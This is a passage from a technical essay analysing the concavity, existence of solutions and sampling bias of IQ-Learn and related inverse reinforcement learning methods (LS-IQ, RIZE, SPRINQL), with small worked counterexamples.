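The middle term causes the failure. The implied reward is concave in Q, and where φ is decreasing, a lower reward means a higher φ. For this process with equal Q-values, the second derivative is (γr − 1 − 2α)/(2α), where r is the common reward. It is positive when r exceeds (1+2α)/γ, which is 2.22 here and corresponds to Q-values above about 28.5. A search that starts near Q = 0 is far from this region at first but can overshoot into it.

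Holding the χ² formula at α for rewards above 2α restores concavity. At Q = (30, 30) both rewards lie on the flat part, so only the starting-state term still curves, and the second derivative is −0.1. Flattening doesn't move the maximum, because the best reward never exceeds 2α. But it weakens the gradient far from the solution. If both Q-values rise together from 30, J* changes at a rate of −0.24 with the plain formula and −0.10 with the flattened one.

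Later papers kept the plain square. *RIZE* (2025) restates the method with a squared penalty on the implied reward. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2024) extend the method to teams in *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*. They give each agent its own soft Q-function and combine the agents' implied rewards with a "mixing network". They minimize a loss, so they need convexity, and they prove it for mixing networks that are convex and non-decreasing. This is the composition rule from the proof above with the signs reversed. Their practical loss applies x + x²/2 to the network's output. That function decreases below x = −1, so their theorem doesn't cover the loss they train with.

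### The feasibility region is not convex

Garg and colleagues address a decreasing φ in their appendix, where they concede that J(π,Q) is then "not so well-behaved everywhere". They define a feasibility region of pairs (π,Q) for which every entry of T^πQ lies where φ is still increasing. They call this region convex and show that it contains the best Q for any given policy. From this they conclude that J(π,Q) has a unique saddle point for every concave φ.

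The region isn't convex in general. In the one-state process with α = ½, a pair belongs to it if both entries of T^πQ are at most 1:

| Policy | Q | T^πQ | In the region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (10, 0) | (1, −9) | Yes |
| Always B | (10, 10) | (1, 1) | Yes |
| A half the time (midpoint) | (10, 5) | (2.63, −2.37) | No |

The region is still not convex when restricted to the pairs J* uses, which are those where the policy is π_Q. For example, the tables (16, 16) and (10, 5) give the rewards (0.98, 0.98) and (0.99, −4.01), which are both allowed, but their midpoint (13, 10.5) gives (1.23, −1.27), which is not. Since r_Q is concave, a lower limit on it gives a convex set of tables, but an upper limit generally does not. J* curves downwards at every table in the region's interior, but the straight line between two such tables can leave the region.

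The conclusion about the saddle point fails too. Although the best Q for a given policy lies in the region, the best policy for a given Q may lie outside it. Suppose the expert picks B 1% of the time, with γ and α as before. J* then has its maximum at Q ≈ (0.69, −2.46), where the learner picks B 4.1% of the time and the objective is −0.123. If Q stays fixed and the policy changes to "always B", T^πQ becomes (2.90, −0.25) and J falls to −1.054, so the solution is not a saddle point of J(π,Q). No other pair can be one, because the policy in a saddle point must minimize the largest value of J over Q, and only the 4.1% policy does that.

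In one-state processes with the plain formula, this happens whenever the learner's least likely action has a probability below exp(−4α/γ²), which is 8.5% here. It affects algorithms that lower J(π,Q) by adjusting the policy directly, but not the maximum of J* or the saddle point of the original problem over policies and rewards. With the flattened formula, "always B" scores 0.738 and J(π,Q) has a saddle point again.

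Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024) found a closely related problem with their method, *SPRINQL*, which learns from demonstrations of several quality levels. It penalizes the squared difference between the implied reward and a reference reward r̄, which it estimates from the ranking of the demonstrations. With r̄ = 0 and only expert data, this is the plain χ² penalty. They prove that the penalized objective is not convex in the policy and that π_Q need not minimize it.

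They replace the objective with a lower bound, which they prove is concave for non-negative Q. To get the bound, they expand the penalty (Q − r̄ − γ·E[V])² and drop the cross term wherever Q exceeds r̄, which leaves (Q − r̄)² + (γ·E[V])² (they omit γ from the expansion). The bound is exact only if Q ≤ r̄ everywhere. But Q adds up future rewards while r̄ is a reward for one step, so with positive rewards and γ near 1, Q will usually be much larger. At Q = (30, 30) with r̄ = 0 and γ = 0.9, the original penalty is 5.6 and its replacement is 1,663. The bound therefore penalizes large Q-values even when the rewards are small. If x − α(x − r̄)² were held constant beyond its peak at each state-action pair, the objective would be concave for every Q, including negative ones, and the solution would not change.

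Hoang and colleagues report an average score of 67.7 on six simulated robot tasks, where expert-level performance is about 100 and the best competing method scores 15.4. These results are weak evidence that concavity helps, because the ablations remove the whole reward penalty or the whole occupancy-matching term, and none of them compares the concave bound with the original penalty.

### The problem was already concave in the reward

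For a given reward, the inner problem in the nested loop has the value

F(r) = min over π of L(π,r) = E_ρE[φ(r)] − max over π of (E_ρπ[r] + H(π)).

For each policy, the expression in brackets is affine in r, so its maximum over policies is convex. When φ is concave, F is a concave function minus a convex one, so F is concave whether or not φ decreases. The nested loop was therefore already maximizing a concave function.

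Since J*(Q) = F(r_Q), the substitution solves the inner problem in closed form, but it doesn't make the problem concave. With a decreasing φ, J* can even fail to be concave in Q when F is concave in the reward. In the counterexample, F(r) is E_ρE[φ(r)] − log(exp r_A + exp r_B), and its second derivative along (1, −1) at the reward (2.376, 2.376) is −2. The same movement in Q also changes the reward nonlinearly, which adds the slope of F times the second derivative of r_Q. The two slopes of F sum to −2.376, so this adds (−2.376)·(−0.9) ≈ 2.14 and gives +0.14 again. At a maximum of F all the slopes are zero and the extra term vanishes, so J* never curves upwards at its maximum, even with the plain formula.

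The change of variables also cannot create a false stationary point, meaning a table where the gradient is zero but J* is not at its maximum. By the chain rule,

∇J*(Q) = (I − γP^π)ᵀ ∇F(r_Q), evaluated at π = π_Q,

where the matrix is the transposed Jacobian of T*. It is invertible, so the gradient of J* is zero only where the gradient of F is zero. F is concave, so every such point is a global maximum. This argument covers every differentiable concave φ, including the plain parabola. For a φ with kinks, it works with supergradients, the slopes of the lines that touch a concave function from above.

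A small gradient also guarantees a nearly optimal objective. Multiplying by the inverse of the transposed matrix increases the sum of the absolute entries by a factor of at most 1/(1−γ). If the absolute entries of ∇J*(Q) sum to S, and no entry of r_Q differs from an optimal reward by more than R, concavity of F gives

max J* − J*(Q) ≤ S·R/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.99, S = 0.0001 and R = 2, the objective is within 0.02 of its maximum. The standard theory of concave maximization, including its guarantees on step sizes and convergence rates, does not apply to the plain formula. For instance, Newton's method can move in the wrong direction where J* curves upwards.

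### Constraints on the reward

Integral probability metrics use φ(x) = x, so J* is concave. But the problem over Q is concave only if the allowed rewards also correspond to a convex set of Q-tables.

A Lipschitz constraint bounds r_Q(x) − r_Q(y), which is a difference of two concave functions of Q and so need not be concave or convex. In the earlier one-state process with γ = 0.9, the midpoint of the Q-tables for the rewards (0, 0) and (2, 0) implied rewards of (1.09, 0.09) for actions A and B. We can add a separate state whose only action leads back to itself and earns 0. If the constraint lets this action's reward differ from B's by at most 0.05 and from A's by at most 2, and lets A's and B's rewards differ by at most 2, both original reward functions satisfy it. At the midpoint, B's reward exceeds the new action's by 0.09, which is more than the 0.05 allowed.

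Kernel constraints can fail in the same way. A kernel that gives each action a similarity of 25 with itself and 0 with the other allows rewards with r_A² + r_B² ≤ 25. The rewards (4, 3) and (3, 4) both lie on the boundary. The midpoint of their Q-tables implies the reward (3.61, 3.61), which violates the constraint because its squares sum to 26.0.

Even so, a convex constraint on rewards creates no false local maxima if it is enforced exactly. T* and its inverse are continuous, so a local maximum among the allowed Q-tables corresponds to a local maximum of F among the allowed rewards, which must be global. A gradient penalty only discourages violations, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

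Total variation avoids the problem entirely. Its constraint, −½ ≤ r ≤ ½, has an upper part that gives a non-convex set in Q and a lower part that gives a convex one. The monotone φ for total variation handles the upper part by staying flat at ½ above r = ½. What remains is

max over Q of E_ρE[min(r_Q, ½)] − (1−γ)·E_p0[V(s_0)], subject to r_Q ≥ −½ at every state-action pair.

The objective is concave and the constraint set is convex. The upper limit on the reward is unnecessary at state-action pairs the expert never visits, since a higher reward there can only raise the learner's term and lower the objective. This formulation enforces total variation exactly, unlike the tanh bound on Q that Garg and colleagues use.

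### Existence and uniqueness

Concavity alone doesn't guarantee that a maximum exists or that it is unique. Bui and colleagues say that convexity of the loss guarantees a unique solution, and Hoang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the saddle point of the unregularized problem. But when φ(x) = x, J* is the expert's log-likelihood, E_ρE[log π_Q(a|s)]. Adding the same constant to every Q-value in a state leaves this unchanged, so if one maximizer exists, there are infinitely many. The Q-values in states the expert never visits don't affect the log-likelihood.

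The log-likelihood may also have no maximum. If the expert always picks A in the one-state process, log π_Q(A) gets closer to 0 as the Q-value of B falls, but never reaches it. The χ² penalty doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't constrain the reward for B. With α = ½, J* is −0.0067 at Q = (0, −5) and −0.00005 at Q = (0, −10), and it approaches its upper limit of 0 only as the Q-value of B goes to minus infinity.

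If the expert visits every state-action pair, the χ² penalty gives exactly one solution. With the plain formula, F is then strictly concave and falls to minus infinity in every direction, so exactly one reward maximizes it. Because T* is a bijection, exactly one Q-table corresponds to that reward. Flattening φ changes neither the reward nor the Q-table. Garg and colleagues state the uniqueness result for strongly convex regularizers, but a penalty averaged over ρ_E is strongly convex only when the expert visits every pair.

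Without full coverage, a lower limit on the reward for B can still ensure that a maximum exists. In the example where the expert always picks A, total variation with this limit gives a reward of ½ for A and −½ for B, and the learner picks A only 73% of the time.

With total variation, the problem can still have many solutions. If the expert picks A 60% of the time, every reward (x, x − 0.405) with both entries between −½ and ½ reproduces that policy and gives the same objective value. So x can be anywhere from −0.095 to 0.5, and each choice gives a different Q-table.

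### From a table to a network

The results so far apply when every Q-value is a separate variable. If Q is instead a weighted sum of fixed features, it is linear in the weights, so J* is still concave in them when φ is non-decreasing.

For the plain χ² formula, the argument that rules out false stationary points works with a full Q-table, but it doesn't apply to a restricted model, because the Q-tables that model can represent may correspond to a non-convex set of rewards. For example, suppose a model can represent only the tables (30+t, 30−t), with a single weight t, and the expert picks A 50.1% of the time. With γ = 0.9 and α = ½, J* has a maximum of −3.509 near t = −0.45 and a lower one of −3.511 near t = 0.43. Gradient ascent with small steps from t = 0.5 ends at the lower one. The flattened formula has no false maximum here, since it is concave along every line.

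Neural networks are not linear in their weights, and no choice of φ guarantees that the objective is concave in those weights. For example, suppose a model has two weights u and v, with Q(A) = u·v and Q(B) = 0, the expert picks A with probability 0.731, and φ(x) = x. The objective reaches its maximum of −0.582 when u·v = 1, which holds at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1). At their midpoint (0, 0) the objective is −0.693, so it is not concave in the weights. The gradient is also zero at (0, 0), which creates a stationary point that is not a maximum and doesn't exist when Q is a table.

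Bui and colleagues write their loss both as a function of the Q-values and as a function of the network weights, but they prove convexity only in the Q-values, with the mixing weights held fixed. Their algorithm updates the weights of the Q-networks and of the networks that generate the mixing weights, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches a global minimum.

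## What if the regularizer depends on the learner's policy?

The theory so far penalizes the reward only on the expert's data. In their online experiments with simulated robots, Garg and colleagues also penalized it on the learner's data. In their appendix, they say only that this makes learning Q-values more stable. The penalty then depends on the policy, and the derivation of J* does not allow for that.

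The instability comes from the χ²-divergence, which is infinite whenever the learner does something the expert never did. With continuous actions, this happens at nearly every state-action pair the learner samples, because a joint torque drawn from a normal distribution almost never exactly matches a recorded one. Only the smoothness of the network keeps the reward at those pairs from falling to minus infinity.

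### The penalty measures a distance to a mixture

Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues analysed the modified penalty in *LS-IQ*. They write it as

ψ(r) = αc·E_ρE[r²] + (1−α)c·E_ρπ[r²].

In this section, α is the weight on the expert's data, usually ½, and no longer the scale of the χ²-divergence. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. We can still swap the maximum and minimum in the objective L because the new term is linear in the learner's occupancy measure.

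For a fixed policy, the best reward at each state-action pair maximizes

ρ_E·(r − αc·r²) − ρ_π·(r + (1−α)c·r²).

Setting the derivative to zero at α = ½ gives

r = (1/c)·(ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π),

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. Putting this reward back in, with c = ½, gives the distance that the learner minimizes (apart from its entropy term):

Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π)²/(ρ_E + ρ_π) = 2·χ²(ρ_E ‖ ½ρ_E + ½ρ_π).

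The right-hand side is twice the χ²-divergence from the expert to an equal mixture of expert and learner. Statisticians know the sum on the left as the triangular discrimination. Its denominator vanishes only where neither of them goes, so the sum is always finite, and it reaches its maximum of 2 when the two never overlap. The χ²-divergence to the mixture is therefore at most 1. (The main text of *LS-IQ* gives the limit as ½, but the bound in its appendix works out to 1 for c = ½.)

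In the earlier one-state example, with expert probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and learner probabilities (0.5, 0.5), the χ²-divergence on expert data was 1.778, with a best reward of (0.889, −8). For the same probabilities, the sum above is 0.381, with a best reward of (0.571, −1.333). If the expert never chose B, the χ²-divergence would be infinite, while the sum would be 0.667.

Like total variation, this distance stops changing once the learner and the expert share no state-action pairs. With continuous actions, the learner gets a useful direction for improvement only because the network assigns similar rewards to similar actions.

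### Least squares with two fixed targets

Completing the square in r puts the objective in a familiar form. Up to a constant, it equals

−c·{α·E_ρE[(r_Q − r_max)²] + (1−α)·E_ρπ[(r_Q − r_min)²]} − H(π),

with r_max = 1/(2αc) and r_min = −1/(2(1−α)c). Fitting Q for a fixed policy is then a regression. On expert data, Q(s,a) should equal r_max plus the discounted value of the next state, and on the learner's data it should equal r_min plus that value. At c = α = ½ the two targets are 2 and −2.

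If the expert and the learner both visit a state-action pair, the fitted reward for that pair is a weighted average of the targets. The weight on r_max is the probability that a sample of the pair from the mixture came from the expert. For action A in the example, this probability is 0.9/1.4 = 0.643, so the reward is 0.643·2 − 0.357·2 = 0.571, as before. When α = ½, a learner that matches the expert exactly gets a reward of 0 everywhere.

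This resembles SQIL (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2020), which runs ordinary soft Q-learning with a reward of 1 on expert data and 0 on the learner's. Those values don't fit the formula, since r_min is always negative. In practice, c sets the size of the rewards in the regression, and therefore the scale of Q.

### The softmax policy no longer solves the inner problem

The learner minimizes L, and the penalty enters L with a minus sign. For a given reward, the learner therefore maximizes

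E_ρπ[r + k·r²] + H(π), with k = c(1−α).

So the learner gains by going where the reward is large, whether positive or negative. The softmax policy π_Q is optimal for r_Q, but not for r_Q + k·r_Q². Suppose there is one state with two actions, c = α = ½, and the implied reward is 0 for action A and −6 for action B. Then π_Q picks B 0.25% of the time. Adding the squared term changes the rewards to 0 and 3, so the policy that minimizes L picks B 95% of the time. Telescoping doesn't remove the squared term. It is still an average over the learner's data, so estimating it requires new experience.

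The problem is milder at the solution, because the optimal reward never falls below r_min = −1/(2k), and r + k·r² increases above that point. A higher r is therefore still better for the learner, although the differences between rewards change. If the expert picks A 90% of the time, the learner picks A 72.2% of the time at the true saddle point. An algorithm that alternates between the best reward for the current policy and the softmax policy for that reward settles at 74.4%. This inconsistent update ends up closer to the expert here because it ignores the bonus for visiting B, where the reward is strongly negative. If the entropy weight is 0.01 instead of 1, both procedures give 89.8%, because the rewards are small when the learner nearly matches the expert, and their squares are even smaller.

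Al-Hafez and colleagues correct the policy update with a second function, the regularization critic:

C(s,a) = E[Σ_t γ^t·r(s_t,a_t)²], starting from s and a and then following π.

They add k·C to the soft Q-function and take the softmax of the sum. Their paper describes this as the exact solution of the inner problem, which is true once the policy has stopped changing. Before that, C describes the current policy, so the softmax is one step of policy improvement on the reward r + k·r².

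Learning the critic C means solving a Bellman equation in the forward direction, from a reward to a value, which the inverse operator was meant to make unnecessary. The algorithm updates C a little at each step instead of solving for it completely, but the policy again depends on a function with no closed form in terms of Q.

### An exact objective in a single Q-function

A different change of variables removes the need for the extra critic. The derivation is our own, as are the numerical examples in this section. Take c = α = ½, so k = ¼, and let x be the reward to which the learner actually responds:

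x = r + r²/4 = (1 + r/2)² − 1.

No r gives an x below −1. Every x above −1 comes from two values of r, namely −2 ± 2√(1+x). The expert's term is r − r²/4 = 2r − x, so the larger value is always the better choice. Substituting it gives

φ(x) = 4√(1+x) − x − 4, for x ≥ −1.

The learner's terms are now −E_ρπ[x] − H(π), which is ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning on x. The argument for J* therefore applies again, with the implied reward T*Q standing for x:

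max over Q of E_ρE[φ(r_Q)] − (1−γ)·E_p0[V(s_0)], subject to r_Q ≥ −1 at every state-action pair.

The formula for φ rises to 1 at x = 3, where r = 2, and then falls. Setting φ(x) = 1 for all x > 3 doesn't change the solution, because the optimal r never exceeds 2.

The same φ follows from the general recipe for f-divergences. With t = ρ_π/ρ_E, the triangular discrimination is the f-divergence of

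f(t) = (1−t)²/(1+t).

Minimizing f(t) + t·x gives t = 2/√(1+x) − 1, which is non-negative exactly when x ≤ 3. Inserting it returns 4√(1+x) − x − 4, and beyond x = 3 the minimum is f(0) = 1. The numbers from the example agree as well:

| Action | Expert | Learner | r | x = r + r²/4 | φ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.653 | 0.490 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.333 | −0.889 | −1.778 |

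The expert's average of φ(x) is 0.263 and the learner's average of x is −0.118. Their difference is 0.381, which equals the distance computed directly.

For other weights and strengths, the same steps give

φ(x) = [(√(1+4kx) − 1)/(2k) − αx]/(1−α),

for x from −1/(4k) to (1+α)/(4α²c), and a constant above that. As α approaches 1, this becomes x − c·x², the plain penalty on expert data.

This φ is concave and never decreases, so J* is concave in Q, and the Q-tables that satisfy the lower limit on r_Q form a convex set. The softmax policy is again optimal. For the expert who picks A 90% of the time, maximizing this J* gives the correct 72.2%. Garg and colleagues could have included this divergence in their list, and their theory would still hold.

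Enforcing the lower limit is harder, because it applies even at state-action pairs the expert never visits. On the five-action grid with γ = 0.99, Q = 0 already breaks the limit, so every Q-value would have to start at about 60. The slope of φ also grows without bound near x = −1. These problems are manageable with a table, but with a neural network and continuous actions, a program can check the limit only at sampled pairs, and the learner's own actions are the natural ones to sample. The squared penalty on the learner's data has much the same effect without a hard limit, but it either makes the policy update wrong or requires a second critic.

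### What made LS-IQ work better

Al-Hafez and colleagues tested an algorithm with several changes besides the change to the critic. The reward has known bounds, so the Q-function without entropy does too. At c = α = ½ and γ = 0.99, it lies between −200 and 200. They keep the entropy in a separate function and clip the regression targets to this range.

Al-Hafez and colleagues also change what happens when an episode ends. The implementation of Garg and colleagues gives the state after the final step a value of zero. In the regression, a step that ends the learner's episode then has a target of −2, so falling over is penalized like a single bad step. Al-Hafez and colleagues instead treat the final state as one that gives a reward of r_min forever, which makes the target −200. They ran an ablation on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, with clipping in both versions. The agent learned the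 task with the new treatment, but some runs failed without it. In the failed runs, the Q-value of continuing to walk was close to or below that of falling.

Their last change replaces the regression target on expert data with the constant r_max/(1−γ), which is 200. They concede that this is not equivalent to the original problem and that they can justify it only intuitively. A process with one state and one action shows how large the discrepancy is. The learner matches the expert automatically, and the mixture objective gives a reward of 0 and a Q-value of 0. With the constant target, and with the next state's value held fixed during each update, Q converges to 196 and the implied reward to 1.96. The fitted reward no longer shows where the learner differs from the expert.

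The main experiments cover five standard locomotion tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) and a new one with a simulated Atlas robot. The standard tasks used 1, 5, 10 and 25 expert trajectories and five random seeds. The baselines were SQIL, two variants of IQ-Learn, and two adversarial methods, GAIL and VAIL. *LS-IQ* reports performance equal to or better than every baseline, but only plots the learners' scores, on a scale set by the expert's return (6,233 on Humanoid, for example). In further experiments without the expert's actions, a model trained on the learner's transitions filled them in, and performance stayed similar.

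A separate comparison with ten seeds and five trajectories (100 for Atlas) tested the algorithm with and without the extra critics. The critics had little effect, which fits the calculation above, where the correct and incorrect policy updates are nearly the same when the learner is close to matching the expert. The constant target improved performance substantially. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the mixture divergence itself, since the constant target departs from it.

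### Targets that move during training

*RIZE*, a successor from 2025, replaces the fixed reward targets with adaptive ones. It penalizes

c·{E_ρE[(r − λ_E)²] + E_ρπ[(r − λ_π)²]},

and adjusts λ_E and λ_π during training to make these squares small. It also trains a critic that represents the whole distribution of returns, and uses the mean of that distribution as Q. The policy update is the usual one for the soft Q-function, without a regularization critic, so the mismatch in the inner problem remains.

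For a given reward, the best λ_E is the expert's average reward and the best λ_π is the learner's. If both targets fully adapt, the regularizer therefore penalizes only the variance of the reward within each dataset and no longer limits the reward itself. At a state-action pair that only the expert visits, the best reward is λ_E + 1/(2c). If λ_E rises to this value, the best reward rises by another 1/(2c). At pairs that only the learner visits, the best reward falls in the same way. *RIZE* includes a lemma that the reward converges to a weighted average of the two targets, but that average leaves out the 1/(2c), and the targets themselves have no fixed range. When the datasets overlap enough, the variance penalty still keeps the differences between rewards finite. Otherwise, keeping them finite depends on the learning rate of the targets and the smoothness of the network.

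*RIZE* compares its method with IQ-Learn, LS-IQ and SQIL on HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, using 3 and 10 demonstrations and five seeds. It reports that its method beat LS-IQ and SQIL, that IQ-Learn was the only competitive baseline, and that only its method reached expert level on Humanoid. One of the main comparisons plots only the best 25% of episode returns, which hides failures.

An ablation on Ant with three demonstrations is more informative about the penalty. One variant sets both targets to zero, which gives the mixture penalty that LS-IQ analyses, without LS-IQ's other changes. Adapting both targets gave the most robust training, while the variants that adapted only one gradually lost performance. This is evidence for adaptive targets, but on only one task. Because the ablation varies only the targets, it doesn't show how much of the advantage over LS-IQ comes from the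 distributional critic.

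## What changes when the objective is estimated from samples?

J* contains an average over next states and an average over starting states:

J*(Q) = E_ρE[φ(Q(s,a) − γ·E[V(s')])] − (1−γ)·E_p0[V(s_0)].

A program that has the transition probabilities can compute both terms of the objective exactly. Demonstrations contain only recorded steps (s, a, s'), usually with one next state per state-action pair. Replacing the average over next states with that one sample biases the objective, because φ is nonlinear. The starting-state term avoids this bias because it is linear in V, but its estimate depends on which steps the program samples and how it weights them.

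### One next state per step

Let r̂ = Q(s,a) − γ·V(s') be the sampled reward, computed from the recorded next state. Its average over next states is the implied reward r_Q, but the average of its square is larger than r_Q². A mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance, and only V(s') varies, so

E[r̂²] = r_Q² + γ²·Var[V(s')].

Suppose V(s') is 0 or 10 with equal chance and γ = 0.9. The variance of V(s') is 25, so sampling adds 0.81·25 = 20.25 to the expected squared reward. If the true reward is 0, then Q(s,a) = 4.5 and the sampled reward is either 4.5 or −4.5. The χ² penalty divides the squared reward by 4α, so sampling increases the expected penalty by γ²·Var[V(s')]/(4α), or about 5.1 at α = 1.

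Kang proves the same identity for the squared error in the soft Bellman equation and notes that more data doesn't remove the extra term. Drawing two independent next states from the same state-action pair does remove it, because the product of their two sampled rewards averages to r_Q². Researchers therefore call this the double-sampling problem. A simulator that can return to an earlier state can supply the second sample, but a fixed set of demonstrations usually doesn't contain one.

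For any concave φ, Jensen's inequality gives

E[φ(r̂)] ≤ φ(r_Q),

so on average the sampled objective never exceeds J*. The gap depends on φ. It is zero for φ(x) = x, but for reverse KL, where φ(x) = −exp(−x−1), the same two next states make the expert's term 45 times as negative. Forward KL needs positive rewards, and with r_Q = 1 the sampled rewards are 5.5 and −3.5, so half of the samples fall where φ is minus infinity. Concavity survives sampling, since every r̂ is concave in Q and the argument for a non-decreasing φ applies to each sample separately.

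The extra term also moves the solution, because it depends on Q. Suppose an agent starts in a lobby, where its only action leads with equal chance to one of two rooms that it can never leave. The first room has two actions, and the expert picks A 90% of the time. The second room has one action. With γ = 0.9, α = 1 and unlimited data, the two versions of the χ² objective give these solutions:

| Quantity | Exact average over next states | One next state per step |
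|---|---|---|
| Value of the first room | 3.45 | 1.89 |
| Value of the second room | 0 | 1.55 |
| Reward for A | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Reward for B | −1.42 | −1.60 |
| Reward in the second room | 0 | 0.15 |
| Learner's probability of A | 82.9% | 83.3% |

The variance penalty makes the values of the two rooms more similar. Adding a constant to all the Q-values in a room changes the room's value but not the policy there, so the optimizer can reduce the variance without changing the learner's behaviour much. The bias therefore hardly affects imitation here, but it does distort the reward.

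The problem doesn't arise when transitions are deterministic, as in language models, because V(s') then has no variance. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) applies IQ-Learn to placing components on a chip, where transitions are also deterministic, and computes the reward directly as Q(s,a) − γ·V(s').

When transitions are random, one sampled next state can still give an unbiased estimate if φ is written as φ(x) = min over t ≥ 0 of (f(t) + t·x), because the expression being minimized is linear in the reward. But this requires learning a second function, t(s,a), by minimizing over t while maximizing over Q. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) also adds a second function, which predicts V(s') so that the variance can be subtracted.

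Many programs take V(s') from a target network, a slowly updated copy of Q that each gradient step treats as fixed. With the χ² penalty, the variance is then constant within each step and no longer biases the gradient. But the step leaves out how changing Q changes V(s'), so it doesn't follow the gradient of J*. Garg and colleagues found target networks helpful on robot tasks but saw no benefit in their offline experiments.

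### Three estimates of the starting-state term

By the telescoping identity, (1−γ)·E_p0[V(s_0)] equals the average of V(s) − γ·V(s') under any valid occupancy measure. A program can therefore estimate this term from starting states, expert transitions or a replay buffer of the learner's past experience. One next state per step is enough for all three.

| Data | Quantity averaged | When the estimate is exact on average |
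|---|---|---|
| Starting states | (1−γ)·V(s_0) | The starts come from p_0 |
| Expert transitions | V(s) − γ·V(s') | The starts come from p_0, step t has weight proportional to γ^t, and no episode stops early |
| Replay buffer | V(s) − γ·V(s') | The same conditions, for any mixture of past policies |

The replay buffer needs no correction for containing data from older policies. Each policy's occupancy measure satisfies the same linear equation, so any weighted average of these measures does too.

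With the weights γ^t, the sum along one trajectory of T steps simplifies to (1−γ)·(V(s_0) − γ^T·V(s_T)). Apart from the last term, expert transitions give the same estimate as starting states. At γ = 0.99, the factor γ^T is 0.00004 after 1,000 steps but 0.37 after 100, so the last term matters when episodes are cut off early.

Programs usually sample steps uniformly instead. The average over a trajectory is then

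(V(s_0) − V(s_T))/T + (1−γ)·(average of V(s_1), …, V(s_T)).

For a trajectory of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, the exact term gives the starting state a weight of 0.01. Uniform sampling gives that state a weight of 0.001, each of the next 999 states 0.00001, and the last state −0.00099. When the trajectory is long, uniform sampling amounts to letting the agent start anywhere along the expert's path. This is also a valid problem if the program samples the expert's reward term in the same way.

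Combining uniformly sampled expert steps with separately sampled starting states creates a mismatch in weights. In the 1,000-step trajectory, raising every Q-value by 10 in every state after the first leaves the policy unchanged but raises the unregularized objective by 0.09. Garg and colleagues report that V(s_0) overfits when they estimate the term from starting states, and they attribute this to optimizing Q only in those states. The mismatch may also contribute. Estimating the term from expert transitions avoids the mismatch, because V(s) − γ·V(s') then has the same weights as the expert's reward.

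For online training, drawing half of the steps from the replay buffer and half from the demonstrations reportedly worked best. When a time limit cuts the learner's episodes short, the last state's value appears only with a negative sign in the term that J* subtracts, unless the agent visits that state again. Raising this value therefore increases J*. In expert data, the expert's reward term contains the same value with the opposite sign, so the two cancel when φ(x) = x. For the learner's half, only a penalty or the smoothness of the network limits the increase.

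Recording a time limit as a real ending causes a different error because it sets the value of the last state to zero. If every value is 100 and γ = 0.99, each step should contribute 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1 to the average. The last step instead contributes 100, which raises the average over 1,000 steps from 1 to 1.099.

Garg and colleagues also tested how adding data from the learner to the demonstrations affects performance. In a small process, one action leads from the starting state to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and the agent can move from s₂ to s₁. The only demonstration never visits s₂. In 100-step episodes, behavioural cloning averaged a reward of 54, while SQIL and online IQ-Learn both reached 100.

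The replay estimate of the starting-state term cannot explain this result if every Q-value is a separate variable. The Q-values in s₂ affect that term only through V(s₂), and two actions with equal Q-values receive equal gradients, so neither becomes more likely. A penalty on the learner's rewards could explain the result, because it pulls Q(s₂,a) towards γ·V(s'), which favours the action leading back to the expert's states if those states have higher values. Garg and colleagues describe such a penalty for their continuous-control experiments, but don't say whether they used it here.

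### The offline loss

If the program estimates both terms from the same expert transitions, the next-state values cancel in the linear part. With the plain χ² formula, the result is a loss to minimize:

E_ρE[V(s) − Q(s,a)] + (1/(4α))·E_ρE[(Q(s,a) − γ·V(s'))²].

The first term is the behavioural cloning loss, −log π_Q(a|s). The second term contains the sampled reward, so it also contains the variance bias. Any advantage over behavioural cloning must come from the second term or from differences in implementation.

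Garg and colleagues note that the loss matches that of conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline reinforcement learning method, when every reward is zero. The usual CQL loss is

c·E[V(s) − Q(s,a)] + ½·E[(Q(s,a) − target)²].

The first term lowers the Q-values of actions missing from the data relative to those of recorded actions. The target is the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If the rewards are zero and the value is the soft value, the target becomes γ·V(s'), and the two formulas agree up to an overall factor when c = 2α.

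The two objectives are similar only in form. In CQL, the squared term fits Q to known rewards, and setting all those rewards to zero would remove the task. In IQ-Learn, the rewards are unknown, and the squared term keeps the rewards implied by Q small. CQL also normally holds its target fixed during each gradient step, while the gradient of J* includes the effect of Q on V(s').

The offline loss has no minimum if the data contain no B, as in the earlier example where the expert always picks A. With little data, this can happen even when the expert picks B 10% of the time, since ten recorded choices contain no B with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%.

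*SubIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) argues that a handful of expert demonstrations gives an inaccurate estimate of the expert's average reward, and that any offline method based on matching distributions has this problem. It adds larger sets of lower-quality demonstrations with smaller weights, which reduces the sampling noise but changes the target. For example, if the expert picks A 90% of the time and a weaker demonstrator picks it 50% of the time, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give a combined target of 78%. Like SPRINQL, it also includes a reference reward, which partly counteracts this shift.

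### Continuous actions bring back a second player

With continuous actions, V(s) becomes the logarithm of an integral of exp Q(s,a) over all actions. When Q is a neural network, there is no formula for this integral, and approximating it on a grid is impractical. The simulated Humanoid has 17 joint torques, so a grid with ten values for each would contain 10^17 actions.

Garg and colleagues therefore train a separate policy network, the actor, and alternate between two updates:

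1. With π fixed, change Q to increase J(π,Q), which uses V^π instead of V.
2. With Q fixed, change π to increase the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) over stored states and the actor's own actions.

The second step comes from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and moves π towards the softmax policy π_Q. For a non-decreasing φ, this step lowers J while the first step raises it, so the optimization has two players again. However, the target for π depends only on Q, so training π is simpler than training a policy adversarially.

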